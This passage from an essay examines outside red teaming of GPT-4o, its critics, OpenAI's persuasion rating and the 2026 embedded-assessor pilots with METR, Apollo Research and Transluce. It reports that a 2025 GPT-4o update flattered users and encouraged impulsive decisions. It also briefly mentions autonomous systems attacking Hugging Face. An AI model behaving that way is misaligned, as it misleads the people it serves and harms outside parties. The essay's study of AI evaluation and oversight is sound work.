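The fourth limit weakens the argument about conflicts of interest, since a researcher who benefits from early access has a stake in keeping it. The last limit is a good reason to keep a dangerous prompt secret, but a much weaker reason to stop a tester from saying publicly whether the safeguards seemed adequate.

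Ahmad and colleagues also write that developers need to combine red teaming with "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks testers find. OpenAI had neither for the individual testers of GPT-4o.

### The critics and the replies to them

The main academic and policy criticisms are about red teaming in general or about other models, and none of them examines the GPT-4o tests.

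Michael Feffer and four colleagues published *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* in January 2024, four months before GPT-4o came out. They surveyed industry cases and research papers and found that "red-teaming" covered exercises with very different purposes, participants and consequences. A reader who learns only that a company "red-teamed" its model therefore can't tell how much reassurance to take. Feffer and colleagues think companies may well use the method effectively in private, but they argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

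OpenAI can reply that it made more than a vague claim about testing GPT-4o, since it gave the dates, phases and number of testers. But it did not publish how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded or what result would have stopped the release. There is little disagreement that red teaming alone is "not a panacea", as Ahmad and colleagues write, citing Feffer's paper.

In a 2023 policy brief for the New York research institute Data & Society, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues accept that red teaming can find particular flaws, but they want companies to combine it with audits, impact assessments and a role for the people a system affects. OpenAI says it also uses other methods, including automated tests and third-party assessments. This answers the objection to relying on red teaming alone, but not the objection about accountability,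 because no outside body could require OpenAI to act on what the GPT-4o testers found.

A later criticism is about what happens to the findings. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) discusses a public competition in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in two models that anyone could download. Jen Weedon, who has led red teaming at a games company, welcomes the competition but asks who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve a response. She writes that outsiders can't distinguish real safety work from "accountability theater" without knowing whether findings change anything.

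The evidence from GPT-4o on her question is mixed. OpenAI connected the red teamers' discovery of the imitated voice to safeguards and new tests, so at least one finding had consequences. It described other problems, such as the foreign accents in languages other than English, without reporting a remedy. Weedon's other worry, that a focus on exotic new dangers pushes aside familiar harms, applies less to GPT-4o because its testers covered misinformation, self-harm and bias as well as people's emotional responses to the model.

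Other critics worry about what companies gain from the academics themselves. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's and argues that such funding helps companies look responsible and find sympathetic researchers. The paper is about research funding, so it applies only loosely to red teaming, but a long list of experts could have a similar effect on readers. Ahmad and colleagues count "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits of red teaming.

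There are good replies to this. The known fees for testing GPT-4 were small compared with a research grant, and OpenAI says explicitly that taking part is not an endorsement. It also left out the testers' affiliations, so it did not use their universities' names to gain credibility. If every academic refused, OpenAI would have to rely more on its own staff and on commercial testers. The main risk is that readers see the names and assume the experts approved the result.

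### A value judgement in the persuasion rating

The choice of threshold affected how OpenAI rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people. The Preparedness Framework covered four dangers at the time: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for the other three. OpenAI uses the highest rating as the overall one, so it rated GPT-4o a medium risk.

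The medium rating came from tests of text, in which OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive than the human material overall, but it was in three of twelve cases. Under thresholds OpenAI had set before the study, this put the model just over the line between low and medium.

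To assess voice, which it rated as low risk, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted their opinions 78% as much as clips of human speakers did, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, both effects had almost disappeared.

Someone who cares most about the average effect could reasonably have rated the text as low risk too, but someone worried about propaganda might give more weight to the three results out of twelve in which the AI did better, because a propagandist can choose the topics on which the AI works best.

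Three out of twelve could be a poor or an impressive result, depending on how OpenAI counted, which it does not explain. If any lead counted, an AI as persuasive as human writers would come out ahead about six times, so three would be a poor score. But if OpenAI counted only clear leads, each with a 5% probability of arising by luck, three or more in twelve independent comparisons would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. The medium rating is easier to understand if OpenAI counted only clear leads.

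Fixing the thresholds in advance prevented OpenAI from moving them to suit the results, but someone still had to decide where to set them and choose professional writers as the comparison. An AI that only equals a professional could still be dangerous because it can write for millions of people at little cost. The choice between low and medium ratings did not affect the release, since the framework allowed both.

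Wikman-Svahn is not known to have commented on the rating. The rating is only an example of the kind of value judgement that he and his co-authors described in climate science.

### When warnings met a launch

Two episodes give some evidence of how much testing could influence OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o, though both seem to involve the company's own staff.

In July 2024, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in *The Washington Post* that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the Preparedness tests. They cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. It then compressed the tests into one week.

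An unnamed member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted the timing had been tight. A spokesperson denied OpenAI had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In the system card, published the following month, OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model throughout its development, with a "final sweep" before launch. The week of testing the newspaper described may have been that sweep.

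The report doesn't show that OpenAI ignored its outside red teamers. But a company that plans the launch party before it has the test results probably expects them to be good, and a tester would need very strong evidence to change the company's mind. OpenAI also released the text version before the outside testing had finished.

The second episode is more direct evidence. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model could also encourage anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and it explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

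The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let this kind of concern block future launches, even when the measurements look good.

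OpenAI says internal experts did this testing, so the testers who had doubts were probably employees. The episode supports OpenAI's argument that skilled people notice problems that nobody has built a test for yet. It also supports the critics, because OpenAI overruled these testers. Outsiders with less access to the decision-makers would probably have had even less influence.

### Embedded assessors in 2026

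By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside organisations work inside their offices. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" that September, after the company's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

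Anthropic was the first to announce an arrangement, on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Their terms differ. Apollo Research published details in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

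| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Intended to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
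| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right to explain redactions has already been useful. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and readers at least know that they can't check much of the evidence. METR also wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. This is broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement, though the assessment may have had separate terms.

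OpenAI's terms for a pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, include some protections that the individual testers of GPT-4o are not known to have had. Transluce takes no payment and can bring disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. However, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

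Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that only two of the four partners seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like".

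In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of what was promised. He adds that the work of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looks much like ordinary contract work. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

Timing is another possible source of influence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles in September under which it wants time to fix problems before assessors make them public. This is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but if a finding concerns the company's own conduct, the public might learn of it only after a launch.

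In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. A month later, Anthropic published its terms, which rule out a veto on METR's reports. That answers part of the objection about authority, but it doesn't make METR a regulator. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but that rule doesn't address social ties.

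Embedded assessors can examine much more than Wikman-Svahn and the other GPT-4o testers could. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model shortly before release. OpenAI did better with GPT-4o, since some red teamers tried early checkpoints. But Apollo Research also points to dangers that arise from a company's internal use of a model or from its poor monitoring, which a person who talks to the model through a test interface is unlikely to find.

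Under the published terms, the companies still choose the assessors, and the assessors have no power over risk thresholds or releases. Six weeks before its agreement with OpenAI was announced, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.
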